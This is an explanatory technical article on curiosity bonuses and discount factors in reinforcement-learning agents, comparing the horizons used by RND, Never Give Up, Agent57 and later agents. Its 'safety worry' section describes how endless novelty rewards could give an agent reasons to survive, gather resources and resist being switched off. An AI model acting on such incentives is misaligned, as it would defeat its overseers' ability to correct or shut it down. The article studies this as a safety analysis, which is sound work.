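# Giving Curiosity Rewards a Shorter Horizon than Task Rewards

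## What are curiosity bonuses, discount factors and horizons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers normally tie the reward to a task, such as scoring points in a video game. Many also add a curiosity bonus, a second reward that the agent's own learning system computes when the agent encounters something new or surprising. The bonus keeps the agent exploring when task rewards are too rare to learn from.

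Several well-known agents from 2018 to 2020 count the curiosity bonus over a shorter stretch of the future than the task reward. Their designers chose this because it made learning work better. It also suggests a safety measure, since an agent that counts curiosity bonuses only a few seconds ahead might have little reason to make long plans for the sake of future discoveries.

### Steps, episodes and returns

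At each step, an agent receives an observation (in an Atari game, the picture on the screen), picks an action and gets a reward, which is a single number and very often zero. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent gets more reward. Researchers call the task reward "extrinsic" and the curiosity bonus "intrinsic".

Much of the research on curiosity uses the Arcade Learning Environment, a test bed of dozens of Atari 2600 games. Play is divided into episodes, each of which begins when the game resets and ends at a natural stopping point, often when the player loses their last life, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017).

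The return is the total reward from the present step onwards. It can't be measured in advance, so most agents learn a value function, which estimates the return from a given situation if the agent keeps following its policy. In a neural network, the output that gives this estimate is called a value head. A network can have two value heads, one for the task reward and one for the curiosity bonus.

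### The discount factor and the effective horizon

Most agents do not add up future rewards at face value. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. With γ = 0.999, they count for about 90% and 61%.

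If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The effective horizon is a rule of thumb rather than a sharp cutoff, and in this example about 37% of the return comes from beyond it. An agent is myopic if it gives little or no weight to consequences beyond a short horizon. In the extreme case, γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

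Researchers judge Atari agents by their undiscounted score, but Machado and colleagues note that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum. Part of the reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a reward. With a longer horizon, more actions could have led to each reward, so learning gets harder. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes this trade-off for an agent that controls an engine.

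An agent with two kinds of reward can have two discount factors, γ_I for the curiosity bonus and γ_E for the task reward. A separate weight, β, scales the curiosity bonus relative to the task reward. Halving β halves every bonus, whether immediate or distant, while lowering γ_I leaves the immediate bonus unchanged and shrinks later bonuses by a larger factor the further away they are.

Horizons are measured in steps, and the length of a step depends on the system. Atari games show 60 frames a second, and agents commonly repeat each action for four frames, which makes one decision every fifteenth of a second (*Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, 2016). A horizon of 100 steps (γ = 0.99) therefore lasts about 6.7 seconds, and one of 1,000 steps lasts a little over a minute, in games that can run for many minutes. In a system that makes one decision an hour, γ = 0.99 would give a horizon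 of about four days.

### Why designers add a curiosity bonus

Trial and error works well when rewards are dense, meaning frequent enough for random actions to find them. It tends to fail when rewards are sparse, because training has nothing to reinforce until the agent finds one. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and open doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. An agent that acts at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, which is hours of play, and leaves the first room once every few million.

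A curiosity bonus fills the gap. The agent trains on a combined reward:

reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

The simplest bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. For the nth visit, the bonus can be 1/√n. The bonus is then 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth, so the agent gets a larger bonus for going to states it has rarely visited.

Exact counts are little use when the agent hardly ever sees the same screen twice. Random network distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues introduced, gets round this by measuring familiarity with two neural networks. The target network starts with random weights and never changes. For any screen it outputs a list of numbers, which mean nothing but are always the same for the same screen. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent has met, and its job is to reproduce the target's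 list. After each action both networks process the new screen x, and the bonus is the squared distance between their outputs:

curiosity bonus = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The predictor's error is small on screens like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. The learning system then divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary, which keeps the bonus's scale steady from game to game.

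Copying a random network avoids a problem with many earlier bonuses, which rewarded errors in predicting what would happen next. An agent with such a bonus could collect reward forever by watching television static, because static is unpredictable. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where their setup sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent with a next-observation bonus ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms, since it could not predict whether the next step would carry it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points. Random network distillation averaged 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same basic learning algorithm without any bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. In Pitfall!, another sparse game, none of the three agents found any positive reward.

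Novel observations are also not always informative. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give the example of a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark, or keep the display on and watch it produce random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Inspection is more informative, but over any scoring period of 64 steps or more, an agent that maximises the count bonus they analysed skips it because the changing display earns more. With a bonus for surprising observations, skipping inspection is optimal at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so a shorter horizon would not help in this example.

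Designs also differ in whether the bonus ever runs out. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, because a lasting bonus can pull the policy away from the task. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, designed theirs to last. Their bonus follows the 1/√n pattern, but the approximate count restarts every episode, so a room the agent has visited many times in earlier episodes can earn a bonus again in the next. To keep curiosity from controlling all of the agent's behavior, they also train a policy on the task reward alone.

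### What happens at "game over"

An episodic return includes rewards only up to the end of the episode, while a non-episodic return also includes rewards from later episodes, discounted as usual. Burda and colleagues illustrate why this matters for curiosity with a player, Alice, who is attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. If her return is episodic, a "game over" rules out any reward for future discoveries, so she may become too cautious to try. If it is non-episodic, failure only means replaying the opening, which is tedious because she already knows it well.

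Burda and colleagues made the curiosity return non-episodic but kept the task return episodic. If the task return were also non-episodic, an agent could find some points near the start of a game, then repeatedly lose on purpose to collect them again.

### Two reasons to seek information

People and agents may seek information for its own sake or because it helps with a task. Someone who wanders round a zoo on a free afternoon may just want to see what is there. A driver who phones ahead to ask whether a mountain pass is open wants the answer because it makes arriving on time more likely.

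An agent with a curiosity bonus seeks information for its own sake when it does so to earn the bonus, and the discount factor γ_I sets how far ahead bonuses count. Even without a bonus, the agent will seek information that raises its expected task reward, which is discounted by γ_E. One action can serve both purposes, as when opening a door shows the agent a new room and also brings it closer to the treasure.

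### The safety worry

An agent that earns reward for novelty without end has reasons to do things that nobody asked of it. It has a reason to survive, because it can't discover anything once it is switched off, and a reason to gain resources, because more fuel, money or computing power lets it explore more of the world. It also has a reason to prepare now for novelty that will come much later. A harmless version of the survival incentive already appears in Atari games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on curiosity alone, with no score and no signal that a game had ended. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the agent learned to avoid losing, because losing brings back the same full wall of bricks it has seen many times. The same incentive could lead a more capable agent with access to the real world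 to resist people who want to turn it off.

A short curiosity horizon seems like a natural way to weaken the incentives that curiosity gives an agent to survive, gather resources and prepare. If novelty a thousand steps away is worth almost nothing now, the agent should give up almost nothing now to secure it. Some evidence supports this. In simulations in *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026), planners that chose actions for the information they would yield built a better instrument only if its use fell within their planning horizon, because building it yields no information in itself. But a planner that never builds the instrument also never learns what it would have shown. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 eliminated an information-seeking agent's advantage over a purely reward-driven one on two of three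 problems. So the question is whether a short horizon removes these incentives or only makes the agent explore worse.

The papers that established the practice justify the short horizon by performance, not safety. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues compared several discount factors and kept the combination that scored best. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that exploratory policies can use a smaller discount factor because the curiosity bonus is dense and varies within a narrow range, while the policy devoted to the task should come as close as possible to maximizing the undiscounted score. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), a successor to *Never Give Up*, also gives the reason that the bonus is much denser than the task reward. A few seconds of play contain plenty of bonuses to learn from, whereas in the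 hardest games an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first point.

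## How do existing agents give curiosity a shorter horizon than the task?

Existing agents give curiosity a shorter horizon in two ways. In a per-stream design, such as random network distillation, the agent has one policy and a separate discount factor for each kind of reward. In a per-policy design, such as Never Give Up or Agent57, the agent learns a family of policies. Each policy applies a single discount factor to both kinds of reward, and the more curious policies have lower discount factors.

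Write e_k for the task reward k steps ahead and i_k for the curiosity bonus k steps ahead. The two designs then maximise different sums:

per-stream: Σ (γ_E^k · e_k + β · γ_I^k · i_k)

per-policy: Σ γ_j^k · (e_k + β_j · i_k), for policy number j

Random network distillation and Never Give Up both give curiosity a short horizon, but they treat the task reward differently. Suppose the agent could reach an unseen room with treasure in it 300 steps from now, or after 20 seconds of play. With the settings of random network distillation, the treasure counts for 74% of its value and the novelty of the room for 5%. In the most curious policy of Never Give Up, both count for 5%. The policy in Never Give Up with the longest horizon for points is a different one, which has no curiosity at all.

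### Random network distillation: one discount factor per reward

Burda and colleagues train their agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This algorithm collects a batch of play, works out which actions turned out better than expected, makes those actions a little more likely, and then collects a new batch. With the curiosity bonus added, one round goes like this:

1. The current policy plays 128 copies of the game for 128 steps each, about eight and a half seconds of play per copy. The system records the task reward at each step, capped at 1 and −1, and computes the curiosity bonus.
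2. It divides the bonuses by the running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary, which depends on γ_I as well as on the size of the individual bonuses.
3. Two value heads estimate the two returns. The task head, V_E, learns to predict the current task reward plus 0.999 times its own estimate for the next step. The curiosity head, V_I, does the same with the bonus and a factor of 0.99. The return is episodic for V_E and non-episodic for V_I.
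4. For each action the system computes two advantages, A_E and A_I. An advantage measures how much better things went after the action than the value head had predicted.
5. The system combines them as A = 2A_E + A_I. PPO makes actions with a positive A more likely and actions with a negative A less likely.
6. The predictor network trains on a random quarter of the new screens.

The weights in step 5 come from the list of settings in the appendix and amount to β = 0.5. The pseudocode in the same appendix uses the unweighted sum A_E + A_I, so an agent rebuilt from the pseudocode alone would give curiosity twice the relative weight.

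Most of the difference between the two horizons comes from the value heads. PPO normally computes an advantage by summing the value head's prediction errors from the current step onward, with the weight on each later error shrinking by a factor of γλ per step. Burda and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so the two windows are nearly the same length, about 17 steps for curiosity and 20 for the task. Rewards beyond those windows affect the policy only through the value estimates V_I and V_E, which are trained to predict rewards over about 100 and 1,000 steps, respectively.

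The design needs two value heads because the two rewards have different discount factors. A return is a sum of rewards, so Burda and colleagues can estimate the extrinsic and intrinsic parts separately and add them: V = V_E + V_I. A single head that outputs only the total wouldn't work, because updating it would require multiplying the extrinsic part of the next step's total by 0.999 and the intrinsic part by 0.99, and the parts can't be recovered from the total. Burda and colleagues had expected two heads to help even with equal discount factors, but they saw no benefit when both returns were episodic.

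The agent still has only one policy, trained on the combined advantage, so it has no separate mode in which it ignores curiosity. It becomes less curious only as the predictor improves and the bonuses shrink.

### Never Give Up: one discount factor per policy

The bonus in Never Give Up is designed to last, so waiting for it to fade is not an option. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues instead train 32 policies side by side, numbered 0 to 31, each with its own pair (β_i, γ_i). Policy 0 has β = 0 and γ = 0.997, so it cares only about the score and looks about 333 steps ahead. Policy 31 has β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99. The discount factors in between follow this formula:

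γ_i = 1 − exp( [(31 − i) · ln(1 − 0.997) + i · ln(1 − 0.99)] / 31 )

For policy 16, the part in square brackets is 15 × ln 0.003 + 16 × ln 0.01, or about −160.8. Dividing by 31 gives −5.188, and exp(−5.188) is about 0.0056. So γ₁₆ is about 0.9944, and the effective horizon is about 179 steps, or 12 seconds. Each policy's horizon is shorter than the previous one's by the same proportion, a little under 4%.

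The bonus weight follows an S-shaped curve instead, which puts most of the policies near one extreme or the other. Working out a few of the pairs shows the pattern:

| Policy | Bonus weight β | Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9970 | 333 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.9959 | 244 |
| 16 | 0.198 | 0.9944 | 179 |
| 24 | 0.299 | 0.9924 | 131 |
| 31 | 0.300 | 0.9900 | 100 |

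Curiosity therefore doesn't increase in proportion as the horizon shortens. The horizon shrinks by more than a quarter between policies 0 and 8, while the agent remains almost incurious. It shrinks by nearly another quarter between policies 24 and 31, where β hardly changes.

One neural network holds all 32 policies. It receives the screen and a label for the policy, and outputs a value for each action under that policy. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Two policies, one curious and one not, would be enough in principle, but Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use more because the two extremes can behave very differently, and a family that changes smoothly between them trains more efficiently.

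The system runs 256 copies of the agent, called actors, at the same time to collect experience. In the original description, each actor keeps one bonus weight throughout training. In the later Agent57 paper, each actor draws a pair at random before each episode. Either way, useless policies get about as much play as useful ones. By default, each policy trains only on play from policies with the same β, so a curious policy's discoveries help the score-seeking policy mainly through the network they share.

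Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report scores from policy 0, whose reward never included a curiosity bonus. Unlike with random network distillation, anyone who wants the trained agent without its curiosity can select this policy.

### Agent57: separate networks, but still one discount factor per policy

Agent57 keeps the 32 pairs but widens the range of discount factors to between 0.99 and 0.9999. Its horizons therefore range from 100 steps (about 7 seconds) to 10,000 steps (about 11 minutes). Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also change how the agent estimates value and chooses a policy.

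Never Give Up has one network for the value of the mixed reward. Agent57 splits this in two:

Q_j = Q_j^E + β_j · Q_j^I

Q_j is the value of an action under policy j. One network learns the task part, Q_j^E, from task rewards, and the other learns the curiosity part, Q_j^I, from bonuses. Both evaluate the same target policy, which picks the action with the highest total Q_j. The curiosity network therefore estimates how much novelty the agent will find while following that policy, rather than how much a purely curious agent could find.

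The split exists because task rewards and bonuses can differ greatly in size and frequency, which makes their mixture hard for one network to learn. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues illustrate this with a 15-by-15 room containing one coin. Picking up the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A score-seeking policy should take the shortest path to the coin, while a strongly curious policy should avoid the coin and visit every other square. When they raised the bonus weight, the single network had difficulty learning the score-seeking policy, and separate networks did much better.

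The split looks a lot like the two value heads of random network distillation, and this is probably where much of the confusion between the designs comes from. But separate networks do not imply separate discount factors. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, learning the two parts separately leads to the same values as learning the mixed reward directly. Their proof relies on a step that works only if both parts share one γ:

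γ · Q^E + β · γ · Q^I = γ · (Q^E + β · Q^I)

Because one term has γ_E and the other has γ_I, they have no common factor to take outside the brackets, and the result no longer follows.

The second change is a meta-controller, which chooses a pair (β_j, γ_j) at the start of every episode. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, the standard model of a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each actor has its own meta-controller with 32 "machines", one per pair. After trying every pair once, it picks a pair at random half of the time. Otherwise it picks the pair with the highest value of

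average score + 1/√n

where the average covers its last 160 episodes and n is how often it chose that pair in those episodes. The second term favours pairs that it has rarely tried. The actor then plays the whole episode with the chosen pair and reports the undiscounted game score back to the meta-controller. Older episodes drop out of the average because the policies keep changing as they train, so an old score may no longer mean much.

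The choices differed a lot from game to game. In Skiing, where the player learns the penalty for a missed gate only at the end of the run, the best pair soon had a high discount factor γ. In Hero, the best pair generally had a high β and a low γ throughout training. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, among others, the agent began with curious, short-sighted policies and later moved to far-sighted ones that focus on the score.

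The meta-controller can choose only from the 32 pairs, so it can't combine strong curiosity with a long horizon. But it also chooses the policy for the final evaluation, based only on score. Agent57 can therefore use a curious policy in that evaluation, as it did in Hero, whereas Never Give Up always uses its policy without curiosity for the reported scores.

The Agent57 paper is inconsistent about these settings, which matters to anyone reproducing them. Its hyperparameter list gives a discount of 0.99 for the intrinsic reward and 0.997 for the extrinsic reward, as though each reward stream had its own discount. But the main text, the proof and the description of the stored training data all use one discount factor per pair. The two listed numbers are the lowest and highest discount factors in Never Give Up, so they are probably left over from that earlier agent.

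The printed formula for the discount factors also has a mistake in it. For policies 8 to 31 it reads

γ_j = 1 − exp( [23 · ln(1 − 0.997) + (j − 8) · ln(1 − 0.99)] / 23 )

For policy 31, the most curious, this gives 1 − 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.99997, a horizon of more than 33,000 steps. Replacing the first 23 with 31 − j, following the pattern of the formula in Never Give Up, gives the intended 0.99. The endpoints stated in the text, 0.99 and 0.9999, are the numbers to rely on.

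### Why the designers chose these horizons

Burda and colleagues first used a discount factor of 0.99 for both task and curiosity rewards. They then tried 0.999 for the task reward, because earlier systems that learned Montezuma's Revenge from expert demonstrations had done best with a high discount factor, which lets an agent anticipate rewards far in the future. Scores improved, but fell when they also used 0.999 for curiosity. They give no theoretical reason for the difference.

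Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say Never Give Up gives curiosity a shorter horizon because the bonus is dense and varies within a narrow range. The range is narrow partly because the design lets long-term novelty multiply the bonus by at most five.

This is an argument that a short horizon is good enough for curiosity, but it doesn't show that a longer one would do harm. Most of the design effort went into the task's horizon. In random network distillation, curiosity's horizon is shorter than the task's mainly because Burda and colleagues lengthened the task's and left curiosity's where it was. None of this work looked for the shortest curiosity horizon that still supports good exploration, which would be useful for a safety argument.

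Long horizons can also make training unstable and increase the amount of data an agent needs, which explains why designers don't use them everywhere. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tried γ = 0.9999 on R2D2, which has no curiosity bonus and was the basis for their Never Give Up agent. With this setting, R2D2 beat the human benchmark in Skiing, but training was very unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark in Skiing. The researchers attribute this to the high discount factor, which makes returns vary more and so requires more data.

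Dense rewards also create a scale problem. A bonus of 1 at every step adds up to a return of 100 with γ = 0.99 and 10,000 with γ = 0.9999, while a single task reward of 1 never contributes more than 1, whatever the discount factor. If a dense bonus has a very long horizon and isn't rescaled, the sparse task reward can become a negligible part of the total return.

### What later agents do

Some later designers kept a shorter horizon for curiosity, and others went back to a single discount factor. The table compares the horizon of each agent's most curious policy with the longest horizon that agent uses for the task.

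| Agent | Discount factors | Horizon of the most curious policy (steps) | Longest task horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | one per reward | 100 | 1,000 |
| Never Give Up | one per policy | 100 | 333 |
| Agent57 | one per policy | 100 | 10,000 |
| MEME | one per policy | 33 | 3,333 |
| Mode-switching agent | equal for both rewards | 333 | 333 |
| BYOL-Explore, Atari | one for both rewards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
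| BYOL-Explore, 3-D tasks | one for both rewards | 100 | 100 |

(For random network distillation, the third column gives the horizon for the bonus alone.)

MEME is the successor to Agent57. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, describe how it passed the human benchmark in all 57 games with 390 million frames of play. It has 16 pairs instead of 32, discount factors from 0.97 to 0.9997 and a maximum bonus weight of 0.1. Its most curious policy looks only 33 steps ahead, or about two seconds, the shortest curiosity horizon of any agent in the table. A meta-controller again chooses a pair for each episode. (The printed formula for the discount factors has a slip here too: the maximum appears where the minimum should be, and read literally it would give all 16 policies the same horizon.)

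In MEME, Kapturowski and colleagues also train all 16 policies on each stretch of play, rather than only the policy that collected it, though that policy gets extra weight. A far-sighted, score-seeking policy can then learn directly from what an exploring policy with a two-second horizon found. Because policies with different horizons and bonus weights produce values of very different sizes, the researchers also rescale each policy's errors so that the policies with large values don't dominate training.

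The mode-switching agent in the table has two value heads but gives curiosity the same horizon as the task. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that switch during an episode between an "exploit" mode, which pursues the score, and an "explore" mode. In one version, the explore mode pursues only the bonus from random network distillation, which a second value head estimates. Both heads use γ = 0.997, which gives a horizon of 333 steps. This design limits curiosity through the length of each burst of exploration, which could be 1, 10 or 100 steps in the experiments. The agent may therefore pursue novelty for only a few seconds before it returns to the score, even though it values novelty over the full horizon.

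Pîslar and colleagues also considered an explore mode with no curiosity bonus, which would pursue the ordinary score at a much shorter horizon, for example with γ = 0.97. They had no conclusive results for it.

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) gives curiosity and task rewards the same horizon. It trains a network to predict its own internal representation of future observations, and the agent's bonus depends on the prediction error. The agent adds this bonus to the task reward with a weight of 0.1 on Atari and 0.01 on eight 3-D tasks that involve finding and using objects. Both rewards share one discount factor, 0.999 on Atari and 0.99 on the 3-D tasks, so curiosity on Atari has a horizon ten times as long as in random network distillation. An enlarged version of the agent still beat the human benchmark in all ten of the hardest exploration games on Atari.

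Guo and colleagues present this simplicity as an advantage, since their agent, unlike Agent57, needs no bandit to mix long-term and short-term rewards. However, their curiosity return is episodic, unlike the one in random network distillation. Their agent also has another setting called a horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that the network predicts when it computes the bonus (8 on Atari and 10 on the 3-D tasks). Shortening this horizon changes what counts as surprising but not how much the agent discounts later surprises.

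*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) adapts the BYOL-Explore bonus to highly random environments and keeps the same learning algorithm, including γ = 0.999.

Unity's ML-Agents, a toolkit for training characters in games and simulations, lets developers set a separate strength and discount factor for each reward signal. The discount factor defaults to 0.99 for both the task reward and the curiosity bonus, so a developer who wants a shorter horizon for curiosity has to lower the bonus's discount factor.

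## How much is distant novelty worth under a lower discount factor?

The small difference between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 compounds because the agent applies the factor once per step. The table gives the weight γ^k on a reward k steps ahead and the break-even size, which is how many times larger than an immediate reward the later one must be to count equally.

| Steps ahead | Time in an Atari game | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 | Break-even size at γ = 0.99 | Break-even size at γ = 0.999 |
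|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 seconds | 0.366 | 0.905 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 33 seconds | 0.0066 | 0.606 | 152 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 67 seconds | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 23,000 | 2.7 |

The break-even size comes from a simple comparison. Suppose the agent can have a bonus b now or a bonus B in k steps, but not both. Waiting is better if γ^k · B > b, so the break-even ratio is

B / b = 1 / γ^k

Solving for k gives the longest wait that a larger bonus can justify:

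k = ln(B / b) / (−ln γ)

With the 1/√n bonus, for example, the first visit to a place earns a bonus ten times as large as the hundredth. That difference makes up for a delay of up to 229 steps (15 seconds) with γ = 0.99 and 2,301 steps (two and a half minutes) with γ = 0.999. In Never Give Up, long-term novelty can multiply the bonus by at most five, which makes up for a delay of only 160 steps in the most exploratory policy. In random network distillation, Burda and colleagues cap the task reward but not the bonus, so a sufficiently strange screen could in principle make up for a long delay.

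A distant bonus must be even larger if the agent has to give up other bonuses to reach it. Suppose the agent can collect b at every step by staying where it is, but nothing during a 500-step journey to a single large bonus. That bonus must be about 15,000 times b to justify the journey with γ = 0.99, and about 650 times b with γ = 0.999. If the destination instead pays B at every step from then on, the break-even ratio of B to b drops back to 152 with γ = 0.99 and 1.65 with γ = 0.999, because the agent is now comparing two endless streams of bonuses.

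### Lower weight, lower discount factor or hard cut-off

A designer who wants an agent to give less weight to distant novelty could lower the bonus weight β, lower the discount factor γ_I, or ignore all bonuses beyond a fixed number of steps. The next table starts from a curiosity bonus with β = 1 and γ_I = 0.999 and shows the weight on a bonus at each distance after each change.

| Setting | Now | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
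|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (β = 1, γ_I = 0.999) | 1 | 0.905 | 0.606 | 0.368 |
| Lower weight (β = 0.011) | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0066 | 0.004 |
| Lower discount factor (γ_I = 0.99) | 1 | 0.366 | 0.0066 | 0.00004 |
| Cut-off after 100 steps, no discounting before it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows match at 500 steps, but a designer who lowers only β has to remove 99% of the bonus at every distance to get that value.

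Under a discount factor, distant novelty is always worth something, so a large enough bonus can make up for the distance. A cut-off makes novelty beyond it worth exactly zero, so no bonus there can affect the agent's choice. The cut-off looks attractive for safety, but it is harder to build because a 100-step cut-off needs a separate estimate for each number of steps remaining, while a value head can learn geometric discounting with a single estimate.

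A cut-off that moves with the agent can also make it postpone collecting a reward forever. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which the agent can move up at any time to collect a single reward, or move right and wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only rewards at the current step and the next one moves right, planning to collect 2/3. At the next step it sees 3/4 a step away and moves right again, so it never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.99 stops after eight or nine moves, when further growth no longer makes up for the delay, and collects about 0.9.

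Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and rarely suffer from this problem, presumably because few games have such a reward structure. They also prove that cutting off a well-behaved discount function does little harm if the cut-off is far enough away, but a short curiosity horizon puts the cut-off close. A cut-off at a fixed date, such as step 10,000 of the agent's life, avoids the problem, but the designer has to choose the date in advance, and novelty keeps its full weight until then.

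### Normalisation raises the price of nearby novelty

In random network distillation, lowering γ_I increases every bonus, including the immediate bonus, which is constant in the table. This happens because the system divides each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which is smaller when γ_I is lower.

The appendix by Burda and colleagues shows the system updating this estimate with each new bonus but leaves the exact calculation to their code. Two simple cases give an idea of the size of the effect. If bonuses at different steps are independent, each with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the return is

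σ / √(1 − γ_I²)

The standard deviation is 22.4σ for γ_I = 0.999 and 7.1σ for γ_I = 0.99, so lowering γ_I makes the immediate bonus 3.2 times as large. If bonuses instead stay high or low for very long stretches, the standard deviation approaches σ/(1 − γ_I), and the same reduction in γ_I makes the immediate bonus ten times as large.

Lowering the discount factor therefore increases the weight of nearby novelty and reduces that of distant novelty. The crossover is 127 steps ahead in the independent case and 254 steps in the persistent one, or roughly 8 to 17 seconds of play. At 500 steps, the weight falls by 97% in the independent case and 89% in the persistent one, compared with 99% without normalisation. A designer who wants to shorten curiosity's horizon without increasing the weight of nearby novelty also has to lower β. Making the raw bonuses smaller would have no lasting effect, because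 the normalisation would cancel the change.

This also makes the main experimental evidence for a short horizon harder to interpret. When Burda and colleagues raised γ_I from 0.99 to 0.999, scores fell. If they calculated the standard deviation with each run's own γ_I, as their description implies, the change also cut the bonus for nearby novelty to between a third and a tenth of its previous size. The lower scores could come from the longer horizon, the smaller immediate bonus, or both.

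### Why the agent doesn't keep to its plan

The weights so far describe how an agent currently values future rewards, but with two discount factors, they poorly predict what it will do later.

Suppose an agent with the settings of random network distillation (γ_E = 0.999, γ_I = 0.99, β = 0.5) is 500 steps from a fork. One branch leads to a coin with a task reward of 1, and the other to an unseen room with a bonus of 5. At this distance, the coin is worth 0.606 and the room 0.5 × 5 × 0.0066, or about 0.016, so the best plan is to take the coin. At the fork itself, the coin is worth 1 and the room 2.5, so the agent takes the room. Its preference switches about 101 steps before the fork, although the agent has learned nothing new.

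The general rule is that a bonus k steps ahead has the relative weight

(γ_I / γ_E)^k

compared with a task reward at the same distance, on top of β. This is 40% at 100 steps, 1.1% at 500 and 0.01% at 1,000. But k is always the distance from the present, so by the time step 500 arrives, the relative weight of its bonus is back to 100%.

Economists call such reversals time inconsistency. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time and can reconsider the plan later. Strotz showed that the person will generally abandon the original plan, even if all their expectations prove correct. The exception, which Strotz called the harmony case, is a constant discount rate. The person then weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1957 as in 1956, and so has no reason to change the plan.

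A discount can depend on distance from the present or on the calendar date, and the difference matters here. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on a birthday. Its weight stays the same as the birthday approaches if someone values it because of the date, but grows if they discount it because it is far away.

Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents that act in discrete steps and whose discounting may change with age. They prove that discounting is consistent exactly when the weights an agent uses at any later step are proportional to those it used at the start. If an agent is indifferent today between two future rewards and the ratio of their weights later changes, it will come to prefer one of them. Making the other slightly larger then produces a reversal, because the agent prefers the larger reward today but switches later. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward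 is, only a single geometric discount factor keeps the ratios fixed.

Curiosity and the task each pass this test separately but fail it when combined, because the ratio between a task reward and a bonus at step 500 changes as the agent approaches that step. Lattimore and Hutter mention that a constant discount factor can represent a fixed chance of dying at each step. Similarly, the agent plans today as if its curiosity had an extra 0.9% chance of switching off for good at each step. Its curiosity never actually switches off, so it is still at full strength when the agent reaches the fork.

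For safety, this means an agent that gives novelty 500 steps away a relative weight of 1.1% should give up very little now to reach it or prepare for it. The weight doesn't determine how curious the agent will be when it gets there.

Strotz described two ways to deal with inconsistency once a person recognises it. One is to precommit, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The other is to choose the best plan among those the person will follow. An agent that could foresee its choice at the fork might lock the door to the unseen room in advance, or take another route to a slightly smaller coin.

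Lattimore and Hutter formalise the second approach as a game in which a different player chooses the action at each step. In one of their examples, an agent can take a sure reward worth 8 or begin a plan worth 9. If it begins the plan, it will change course at the next step and end up with 5, so an agent that anticipates this takes the 8. They prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, a policy from which no single player gains by deviating. But there may be several equilibria with different rewards, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agent should follow.

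### The best plan explores first and then works

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem using an agent that chooses between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00.

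The same thing can happen with curiosity. Suppose an agent can either work at each step, for a task reward of 1, or explore, for a bonus worth 2 after weighting. Suppose also that the bonus never fades. With γ_E = 0.999 and γ_I = 0.99, three possible plans have these values:

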